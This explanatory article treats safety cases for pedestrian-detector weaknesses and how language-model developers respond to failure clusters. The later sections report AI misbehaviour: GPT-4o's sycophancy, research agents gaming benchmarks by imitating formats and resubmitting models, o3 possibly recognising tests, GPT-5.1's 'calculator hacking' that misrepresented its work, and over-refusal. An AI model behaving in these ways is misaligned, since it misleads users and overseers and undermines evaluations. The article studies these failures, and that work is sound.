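For a known condition, developers can measure how often the car meets it and how often the car then fails, and multiply the two rates. The company derived its 5% limit on missed pedestrians this way. Measuring the rates separately takes far less driving than waiting for collisions. If the upper bound on each rate has 97.5% confidence, the product of the bounds has at least 95%. But the method doesn't cover conditions that nobody has identified.

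Extreme value analysis estimates the rate of collisions from near misses. A team records, for example, the smallest gap between the car and another road user in each encounter, and extrapolates from the narrowest gaps to collisions. Betschinske and colleagues consider this promising because studies needed much less driving to obtain collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics. But the results depend heavily on the measure of closeness. The method also assumes that collisions are extreme versions of ordinary near misses. That assumption would fail for a car that normally leaves a wide gap but drives straight at a person it doesn't detect.

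Developers could also use what they already know as evidence that the car is safe. In Bayesian statistics, they start with a prior, the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. A full prior is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues recommend exploring for self-driving cars, requires only a partial description of the prior and assumes the least favourable prior that fits it.

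For example, the developers might be 90% sure, before the road test, that the true collision rate is no more than a tenth of the limit. The least favourable assumption about the other 10% is that the rate is just above the limit, where the car is most likely to pass the test undeservedly. After N km without a collision, the probability that the car meets the limit is at least

P × e^(−sN) / (P × e^(−sN) + (1 − P) × e^(−rN))

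where P is the 90%, r is the limit and s is a tenth of it. This reaches 95% after about 17 million km instead of 60 million. If the developers are only 50% sure beforehand, they need about 65 million km, slightly more than without the prior.

A slice search could in principle justify the 90% if, for example, the company had records of 20 earlier detectors that passed the same search, 18 of which later had a very low collision rate on the road. Without such a record, finding and fixing 50 slices does not support any particular value of P. Betschinske and colleagues found no standard method for turning expert knowledge or data from earlier systems into a prior. They also warn that even small changes to a system can make earlier experience unrepresentative, which is a serious concern for a detector that the developers have retrained many times.

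### What a search can support by itself

A slice search supports a claim about the data it searched. For the hypothetical detector, the developers could write: "Among these 20,000 test pedestrians, a search over 30 attributes found no further group of at least 100 people with a measured miss rate above 15%." This claim is precise, and other engineers can check it by repeating the search.

The developers can strengthen the claim by measuring how often the search finds weaknesses they have planted. They could pick 20 groups, change some of the detector's correct results in each to misses, and run the search. If it finds 16 of the 20, its estimated detection rate for weaknesses of this size is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 56–94%. The developers can only plant weaknesses in conditions they have thought of, so this test does not measure how well the search finds weaknesses in other conditions.

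Any claim about how often the car will fail for reasons nobody has identified needs evidence from driving on the roads where people will use it. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it. For the invented car, the estimate of 0.9 new kinds of failure per 1,000 hours comes from such driving, and it would be the same if the developers had repaired 500 slices instead of 50.

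Field failures can also show where the search needs improvement. For each of the 18 kinds that occurred only once, the developers could check whether the test set had images of the condition and whether the tags could describe it. If 11 of the conditions were in the images but had no suitable tag, a better list of tags might help the developers find similar weaknesses before the next release. If most were missing from the images, they would need to drive in new places to collect more.

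## How does a safety case argue that weaknesses were found and dealt with?

The developers of the hypothetical detector have records of 50 repaired error slices, a final search that found no more, and 20,000 hours of driving with safety drivers. A safety case has to connect this evidence to a conclusion about risk in a way that people who did not collect it can check.

Engineers can write the argument as ordinary text, but many draw it as a diagram in goal structuring notation (GSN). The main elements are:

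- **Goal:** a claim that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 5% of pedestrians 40–60 m away at night".
- **Strategy:** the reasoning that breaks a claim into smaller claims.
- **Solution:** a reference to evidence, such as a test report.
- **Assumption:** a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.

An annex to the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 contains about 20 pages of example SOTIF arguments in GSN. The annex is informative, so developers may structure their arguments differently. A GSN diagram makes it easy to see when a claim has no evidence, but reviewers still have to read a cited test report to judge whether it supports the claim.

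### The argument for the invented detector

The top claim is that missed pedestrians create no unreasonable risk when the car drives in its ODD without a safety driver. For main roads at night, the company has defined this as at most one collision per 20 million km. The argument assumes that future traffic will resemble the traffic in the recordings. Its strategy is to divide the top claim into five smaller ones:

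| Claim | Evidence (all figures invented) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage:** the search covered the stated conditions | A list linking the ODD to 30 attributes, with the number of test pedestrians for each | Some combinations have too few pedestrians |
| **Search:** the method finds groups of at least 100 people with a miss rate above 15% | It found 16 of 20 planted weaknesses | The developers could plant only conditions they had thought of |
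| **Repair:** the developers confirmed, explained and dealt with every slice | 50 records with confirmation sets, tests of the cause and results after the repair | Some of the causes may be wrong |
| **Regression:** the repairs made no other slice worse | Tests of the current network on all 50 slices and on other groups | Small regressions can pass |
| **Residual risk:** the remaining weaknesses cause few enough collisions | 20,000 hours of driving, with an estimated 0.9 failures of new kinds per 1,000 hours | Far too little driving |

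The coverage claim is narrower than a reader might assume from a list of 30 attributes, because the search ignores groups of fewer than 100 people, or 0.5% of the test set. If 5% of the pedestrians stood in fog and 5% were pushing something, such as a pram, only about 50 people would have been pushing something in fog. The search could not have reported that group even if the detector had missed everyone in it. The developers should therefore attach a list of combinations that were too rare to search.

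For the search claim, the developers should also report how often the method finds weaknesses of several sizes, because a single detection rate would hide the difference between small and large groups. Even with perfect tags, a group of 100 people with a true miss rate of 17% has only about a 65% chance of a measured rate above 15%, compared with about 84% for a group of 400.

The repair claim branches into 50 smaller claims, one for each slice. The branch for "night and dark clothing" would contain the confirmed miss rate of 17%, the table showing that distance explained the misses better than clothing, and the tests of the remedy. If a branch contained only a confirmed slice and a retrained network, a reviewer could see that nobody had tested the cause.

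The diagram should state which network version the developers tested for the regression claim, because old test reports can easily stay attached to a claim about a new network.

The residual-risk claim is the weakest, because even 20,000 hours without a collision would leave the upper bound on the collision rate at 50 times the target. Safety drivers also prevented some collisions during those hours, so the car might collide more often without them. More planted weaknesses or better repair records would not make up for this weakness, because the top claim depends on all five claims being true.

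The developers therefore can't use this argument to justify removing the safety drivers. They could narrow the top claim to test drives with a safety driver on board, but the narrower claim would need its own risk target and evidence of how reliably the drivers intervene. If the drivers prevented a collision in all 600 recorded failures, the developers could say with 95% confidence that drivers fail to prevent one in at most about 0.5% of such cases.

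An argument that depends on several claims can be weak even if each claim is fairly strong. If the developers were 90% sure of each of the five claims, and their doubts were independent, they could be only 59% sure that all five were true.

### Planting weaknesses to test the search

A team can plant a weakness by changing a model's recorded results, as the developers in the invented example did, or by training a model to have one. Changing the results takes little work but doesn't change the network's embeddings. Training in a weakness may change them, so it is a more realistic test for methods that search embeddings.

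In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues trained small networks to recognise whether an image contained a square. They taught each network one to three known weaknesses by mislabelling training images that had certain combinations of properties. They checked that accuracy was almost zero on images with those combinations and about 99% on all others.

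They then ran four slice discovery methods on 100 such networks, and each method could return ten groups. They matched a group to a weakness if at least 80% of the group lay inside it, and counted the weakness as found if its matched groups together covered at least 80% of it. In a second experiment, they planted weaknesses in classifiers for COCO photographs and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Planted weaknesses found, artificial images | Planted weaknesses found, photographs |
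|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues developed themselves, missed about half of the weaknesses in photographs. Newer methods may do better. Because the detection rate drops so much between the columns, a developer can't use a rate measured on artificial images to support a claim about street scenes.

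Three details suggest that finding the weaknesses of a real detector could be harder still:

- The planted weaknesses were extreme. A method that finds a group in which the model is almost always wrong may overlook one in which a detector misses 22% of people.
- The methods generally found a smaller share when a model had more weaknesses, and most of them did worse on more narrowly defined ones. A real detector may have dozens of weaknesses, many of them narrow.
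- For the artificial images, Plumb and colleagues tuned the methods on 20 extra cases with known weaknesses. A carmaker doesn't know the true weaknesses of its own detector, so it can't tune a search this way without planting some.

Developers who plant a weakness in a model also have to check that the model learned it. Plumb and colleagues tried to train weaknesses into 90 photograph classifiers, but only 65 learned all the weaknesses intended for them.

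Gannamaneni and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, without training a model. They generated a table of 200,000 rows with nine properties, each present or absent, and made errors more common in rows with certain properties. They also simulated a tagger that made mistakes. Of the 162 possible slices with one or two tags, about 30 counted as weak.

When the tags were good, the method found nearly the same weak slices as an identical search using the true tags. When only 10–40% of the tags for a property were right, a search without error correction found few of the weak slices. A combined list from searches with and without the correction recovered most of them, but included more false ones. The combined list also recovered all the weak slices in the celebrity portraits, where the errors came from a real classifier.

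These results show how well the method copes with wrong tags, but not how many planted weaknesses it finds. One planted weakness affected only rows with two rare properties. If each property occurred independently in about 5% of rows, about 500 rows would have both. At the settings Gannamaneni and colleagues report, the search ignored groups of fewer than 2,000 rows, so it could not have returned that combination. The search with true tags would have had the same limit, so the two searches could agree completely and both miss the combination.

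The result of a planted test also depends on the rule for deciding when a returned slice matches a known one. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method may split a known slice into several groups or merge it with another, so recall, the share of known slices found, can change with the rule. This is partly why researchers often report precision@10 instead.

Konforti and colleagues define precision@10 so that each known weakness gets the score of its best-matching slice. A tool can therefore get a perfect score for a weakness if ten images from one slice are affected by it, even if that slice contains few of the affected images or is one of thousands. The share of planted weaknesses found is more useful for a safety case.

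The developers in the invented example counted a planted group as found if a returned slice contained at least half of its members. If they had required 80%, they would have counted 11 of the 20 groups as found instead of 16. They should choose the rule before the test and base it on what an engineer would need to see to recognise the weakness.

### Where published arguments place systematic weaknesses

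Hawkins builds the argument for his traffic-sign detector in five parts, covering the vehicle's safety requirements, the requirements for the model, the data, the training and the verification. He addresses systematic weaknesses mainly through the performance limit across six listed features, such as rain and glare, and through the report of known insufficiencies to the people responsible for the whole vehicle.

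The verification partly guards against wishful thinking because people who did not develop the model create the verification data and add combinations that experts consider hard, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. If the model fails, the developers may add data, change the design or renegotiate the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog.

This would support parts of the coverage and repair claims in the invented example. But Hawkins doesn't search for weaknesses outside the listed features, and his performance limit applies to an average, which could hide a weak combination. He also follows only one pass through development, so he doesn't show what happens to the argument when a repair causes a regression.

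Hawkins also helped to develop AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method that provides GSN patterns for six stages from scoping to deployment. Borg and colleagues followed it in their safety case for SMIRK, a simulated emergency brake. They chose eight slices in advance, so their results can support claims about groups such as children or distant pedestrians, but not a claim that they would have discovered a weakness in some other group.

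A slice search would fit in the verification part of either argument. If the search uses only terms from an ODD, the safety case should record two possible objections to its coverage claim: the ODD may omit relevant concepts, and the test data may cover real conditions poorly.

### A new slice as a defeater

Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. In one of its examples, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes searching systematically for defeaters as part of building the argument.

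A newly discovered slice is a defeater that comes with data. Suppose the invented safety drivers report several late reactions to people with umbrellas. The developers collect images of 200 such people, and the detector misses 36 of them, or 18%. The developers could add a 51st repair record and retrain the network, but they also need to know why their earlier work did not reveal the weakness:

| What the developers find | Claim it challenges |
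|---|---|
| None of the 30 attributes described umbrellas | Coverage |
| The test set had enough people tagged with umbrellas and a miss rate above 15%, but the search did not report them | Search |
| The developers had already recorded the slice as repaired | Repair |
| The problem began with a network update | Regression |

In this case, no attribute described umbrellas. Retraining the network on images of umbrellas would leave the coverage claim as weak as before. The developers should also add attributes for other things that hide a person's head or shoulders, such as hoods and large parcels, and repeat the search.

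Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and designed a card for recording defeaters. A shortened card for the umbrellas could look like this:

| Question | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | The claim that the search covered the stated conditions |
| Why does it matter? | The detector missed 36 of 200 people with umbrellas |
| Who assessed it? | A test engineer and a perception specialist |
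| When does it occur? | Mostly in rain; found in the safety drivers' records |
| Where does it apply? | The camera network, on all roads in the ODD |
| How will the developers respond? | A lower speed in rain until a retrained network passes its tests; people with umbrellas in dry weather remain at risk |
| Status | Open |

A complete card can still contain poor reasoning. In the example by Gohar and colleagues, a drone's sensors disagree because of problems such as radar clutter or a partly hidden object. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing near the sun, which may help with glare but not with radar clutter. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a two-second limit, which is correct only if there was some other delay as well. The fixed format at least makes these gaps easier for reviewers to notice.

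Developers can't refute every defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. To accept the doubt about the umbrellas, developers would have to explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Without that explanation, a team could complete its safety case by relabelling open problems as residual doubts.

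### Updating the argument from field data

The same paper recommends that developers have a way to investigate defeaters that appear after deployment, starting with the most significant. ISO/PAS 8800 has related requirements for cars. According to Hawkins, developers must take into account insufficiencies observed during deployment when they plan their datasets.

A team can decide in advance which observations would lead it to reopen the argument. At the estimated rate of 0.9 per 1,000 hours, the invented car should have about 4.5 failures of new kinds in 5,000 hours. If the rate has not changed, the chance of nine or more is only about 4%. The developers could therefore reopen the residual-risk claim if they count at least nine in 5,000 hours.

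Gohar and colleagues warn that existing frameworks for continuous monitoring require such triggers to be defined in advance and do not handle changes in context. If the company in our invented example moved its cars to a much rainier city, the count of new failures would reveal a problem only after some had occurred. The developers should therefore include a check of the assumption about future traffic in decisions such as launching in a new city, so that it happens before the cars arrive.

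Defeaters can also come from outsiders, as they did for Waymo from school-bus camera footage in Austin. Complaints, police reports and other people's footage should therefore also be grounds for reopening a claim.

### Confirmation bias and too much to review

The team that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product, and it also chooses the evidence, so it may look harder for results that support its claims than for results that don't. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) warns that flawed reasoning about evidence can make people overconfident and lead them to tolerate faults.

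Looking for defeaters should counteract this, but a team can manipulate the list of defeaters, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". A team might record many minor objections, resolve them all and leave out a serious one. The invented developers could produce 50 records of repaired slices without asking whether 20,000 hours of driving was enough.

One remedy is to have people outside the team search for defeaters, and to record which ones were rejected and why. Developers could also test the reviewers the same way as the slice search, by hiding ten known errors in a copy of the safety case and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found only four, their approval of the real case would be weak evidence that it is sound.

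The amount of material is a harder problem. The full card has 24 fields. If each of the 50 slices led to four defeaters, there would be 200 cards with 4,800 entries. At half an hour per card, one review would take 100 hours, and many of the cards could need another review after a network update. Language models can propose further defeaters, as in the paper on GPT-4 Turbo, but people would then have more to check.

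Reviewers could check a random sample, though it has to be fairly large. If 5 of the 50 repair records had serious errors, a reviewer who checked 10 would have a 31% chance of missing all five. The reviewer would have to check 22 to bring that chance below 5%.

Gohar and colleagues suggest that software fill in most of the basic fields, such as dates and version numbers. They keep the details on the cards because adding them to the diagram would make it unreadable. Developers can also group slices by cause, so that one card covers several slices, and review the most severe cases first. It is still unclear whether these measures keep the work manageable, because Gohar and colleagues present two case studies and leave user studies to future work.

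## How do language-model developers act on clusters of failures?

Developers of language models look for clusters of failures in conversations instead of camera images. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled a million conversations and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Another classifier checked for sycophancy, meaning that Claude agreed too readily instead of challenging the person. The classifier flagged 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

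Developers can respond to a cluster by changing the written policy on how the model should behave, by building a new evaluation, or by creating new training data. The choice depends on what is missing:

| What the developers find | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't clearly say what the model should do | The policy | In October 2025, OpenAI made explicit that its models should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress |
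| The policy is clear, but no test measures whether the model follows it | The evaluations | In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| The policy is clear, a test exists, and the model fails it | The training data | Anthropic trained newer Claude models on difficult conversations about relationships |

An unclear policy is similar to a specification gap in ISO 21448, and a model that breaks a clear policy has a performance gap. Many clusters need all three changes, preferably in the order of the table, because graders need a clear rule to label responses and developers need an evaluation to tell whether new training data helped.

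Developers can test whether a rule is clear by asking several people to apply it to the same responses. When OpenAI had clinicians judge responses to people in mental distress, the clinicians agreed in 71–77% of cases (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). That is much better than the 50% expected from random guessing if half of the responses were undesirable, but the clinicians still disagreed on about a quarter of the responses. Developers could rewrite the rule and repeat the exercise with new responses. If agreement rises, the wording was part of the problem. Otherwise, the experts may disagree about what a good answer is, which more training data won't resolve.

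### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

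The sycophancy came partly from how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes, in what it called an early assessment, that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

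The update had passed several checks:

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test sets | Generally good | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new model | The measures were not detailed enough to show sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

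The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update's training had rewarded the same ratings. A model that learned to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore tend to do well in the trial. A runtime monitor that shares a camera with the detector has a similar weakness. The expert testers supplied the most independent evidence, and OpenAI later called the decision to launch despite their doubts "the wrong call".

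The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so a new policy would not have prevented this. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training methods, system prompts and guardrails. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it was also adding the missing sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

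Willison (2025), who had found the first statement "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second statement explained the failure unusually openly, but the new release rule sets no level of sycophancy that would block a launch. The decision to launch therefore still depends on how much weight managers give to a vague warning.

### What later OpenAI models show

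The April update had also raised concerns about emotional over-reliance on ChatGPT. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on this was not yet part of its release process. The company had promised to test for sycophancy, but it built a test for emotional reliance, a closely related behaviour, only after it had released a version of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 49% of that version's responses in the test broke the company's policy.

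In October, OpenAI used all three outlets. It updated the Model Spec, wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard tests, and retrained the model. OpenAI reported the improvement in three ways:

| | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Undesired responses in automated tests | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians |
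|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | From 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | From 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | From 50% to 3% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns show comparisons with the August version of GPT-5, so the figures don't contradict each other. All of them point to an improvement. OpenAI built the automated tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to score poorly on them, and they probably exaggerate the improvement.

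The figures for real use avoid that problem but have others. OpenAI gives them only as relative reductions, and a 65% fall could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The conversations are also hard to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms, which would be 92% of the messages it flagged.

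The retraining seems to have had few side effects on the existing safety tests. Scores improved in ten of the 11 other categories of disallowed content and fell in one, extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%. However, the share of wrong answers on 4,000 factual questions rose from 49% to 52%, a small slice regression that chance alone would rarely produce.

### Training against sycophancy in relationship advice

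Anthropic's work on relationship advice is a more recent example of using a cluster to guide training. Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, but Anthropic chose relationships because more people ask about them. Relationship conversations made up 12% of the guidance conversations. Sycophantic relationship advice made up about 3%, which was a third of all the sycophancy found.

Anthropic then looked for conditions under which the failures were more common. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

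If pushback had the same effect everywhere, raising its frequency from 15% to 21% would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, a small part of the 16-point gap between relationships and the average. Pushback may have a stronger effect when the subject is a relationship, or the main problem may be that Claude gets only one side of the story, which Anthropic also mentions. Comparing relationship conversations with and without pushback would help distinguish these explanations.

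To create training data, Anthropic collected ways people push back on Claude, such as criticising its first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. It built artificial conversations around these patterns and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the responses against Anthropic's constitution, its document on how Claude should behave. A policy can therefore directly shape training, and an ambiguous passage could lead to inconsistent grades.

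Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave Opus 4.7 the start of each conversation as if Opus 4.7 had written the earlier replies, which makes it harder for the model to change course. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains.

This supports the claim that the new model is less sycophantic, but it doesn't show that the new data caused the change. Anthropic makes no causal claim, because many other things changed between the two models. To test the data's effect, Anthropic would need to compare the model with a copy of Opus 4.7 trained without the relationship data, much like the control with random images for a pedestrian detector. The test conversations also came from areas where earlier models were weak, so they may not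 reveal new weaknesses.

### Can AI agents find the training fix?

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an AI agent that automatically retrains models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried the idea on ten kinds of failure. For each, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

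They scored a method on three to five public benchmarks per failure:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Raising a score from 40% to 70%, for example, closes half of the gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the gap closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero.

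| Failure | Behaviour they tested | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has indicated to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request disguised by a trick | 67% |
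| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group influence the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer | 39% |
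| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

To limit side effects, they rejected any method that lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions so far that the 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. A method could still pass with smaller losses in these areas or with losses in others. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

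The comparison with people is less informative. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and was partly due to luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and neither does Anthropic.

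According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is the average of the best methods from several searches, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. When the best methods from each group are compared, the agents' score is only 20% higher. The experiment suggests that agents can easily try many ideas, but it doesn't show how they would compare with researchers who had the same chance to experiment.

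In another trial, closer to the training of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best dataset, of around 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison favours Sonnet 5's dataset, because Sonnet 5 had been improving its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced both figures.

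*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research can contain undetected systematic errors, partly because optimisation leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply that their experiments use a benchmark, rather than a fallible reviewer, to judge whether a method works. That is a good answer where the benchmark measures the right thing, but it doesn't help with errors that the benchmark misses, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

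### Learning the test, or refusing everything

A model can improve on a benchmark by learning its particular wording or format. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. Across three other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 69% of the gap on one and 2% on another, and widened the gap by 12% on the third. The developers could hardly have predicted which benchmarks would benefit.

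The agents sometimes did this deliberately. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and 26 involved resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded the attempts they caught.

Optimising for several benchmarks makes such shortcuts harder but doesn't remove the problem. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another over several turns and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The top-ranked method therefore did better than the mid-ranked one on the benchmark but not in the audit. They compared only four methods for each of two failures, so this may not hold in general.

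Over-refusal is a side effect that occurs only in models that can decline requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless ones, such as how to kill weeds. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted ones. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the required minimum was 58%.

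Developers should therefore pair each test of harmful requests with a test of harmless requests that use similar words, just as developers of pedestrian detectors pair a limit on missed pedestrians with a limit on false alarms.

### Models that recognise tests, and users who change

A language model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might behave differently because it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the model may also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

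Tests can be very easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from ordinary use or a test. It labelled 99–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from ordinary use. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". A good result is less reassuring when the model can recognise the test, although this ability doesn't prove that the model behaves differently when tested.

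OpenAI instead tests an unreleased model by replaying recent ChatGPT conversations. It removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the model write the next response. Graders then count the failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of these replays as tests.

Replaying conversations can also reveal failures that no test covers. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have exposed the behaviour before release. They included it among the 20 kinds of failure whose frequency they predicted for GPT-5.4.

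The predictions were useful but uneven. Where the rate of a failure changed by at least half between models, replays predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the categories that OpenAI's difficult test prompts also covered, replays were right in 92% of cases and the prompts in 54%. But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replays were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. The worst prediction was for calculator hacking itself. Replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, which would have led anyone relying on them to think the problem was almost solved, but the real rate was 35.2.

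Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Changes in what users wrote mattered less. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for an update to a similar model, but Williams and colleagues caution against extending this result to models with very different abilities.

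Changes in use can mislead a team that compares failure rates before and after a fix. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one OpenAI model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts during deployment. A failure rate may therefore fall after an update for unrelated reasons. Running both models on the same conversations removes the effect of changes in use.

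But a replay stops after one response, so it can't show how people react to the fix. If Claude agrees less readily, more people may push back, and Claude is more sycophantic when they do. Some risks become visible only over several conversations, and OpenAI has since developed safety summaries that give ChatGPT relevant context from earlier conversations. Developers need to measure the failure rate again some weeks after release, when users have had time to adapt.

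Replays also provide little evidence about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Can outsiders check the results?

Nearly all the before-and-after figures for commercial models come from the companies that trained them. OpenAI also used the judgement of outside clinicians, but it recruited them and chose the material. Chen, Wen and Kirchner have published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on open models, but not the one on Opus 4.8.

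Outsiders could run replays without access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is enough to notice a large discrepancy in a company's claims, but not to confirm that a failure rate has halved. Auditors would also need access to the new model before its release to make any prediction.

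### Why the methods for vehicles don't carry over easily

The developers of the invented detector could derive a 5% limit on misses from a tolerable number of collisions. A similar calculation for a chatbot would be

allowed rate of bad responses = allowed harms / (risky conversations × share of bad responses that lead to harm)

Developers can estimate the number of risky conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 500 million weekly users it reported in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week. But developers have no equivalent of a car's stopping distance for calculating whether a bad response will lead to an injury. The effect depends on the person, on what friends or doctors say, and on what the person would have done anyway. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether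 Claude changed anyone's mind.

Without that last term, developers mostly compare a new model with the previous one. A 65% reduction is an improvement, but developers can't tell from it whether the remaining 35% is tolerable.

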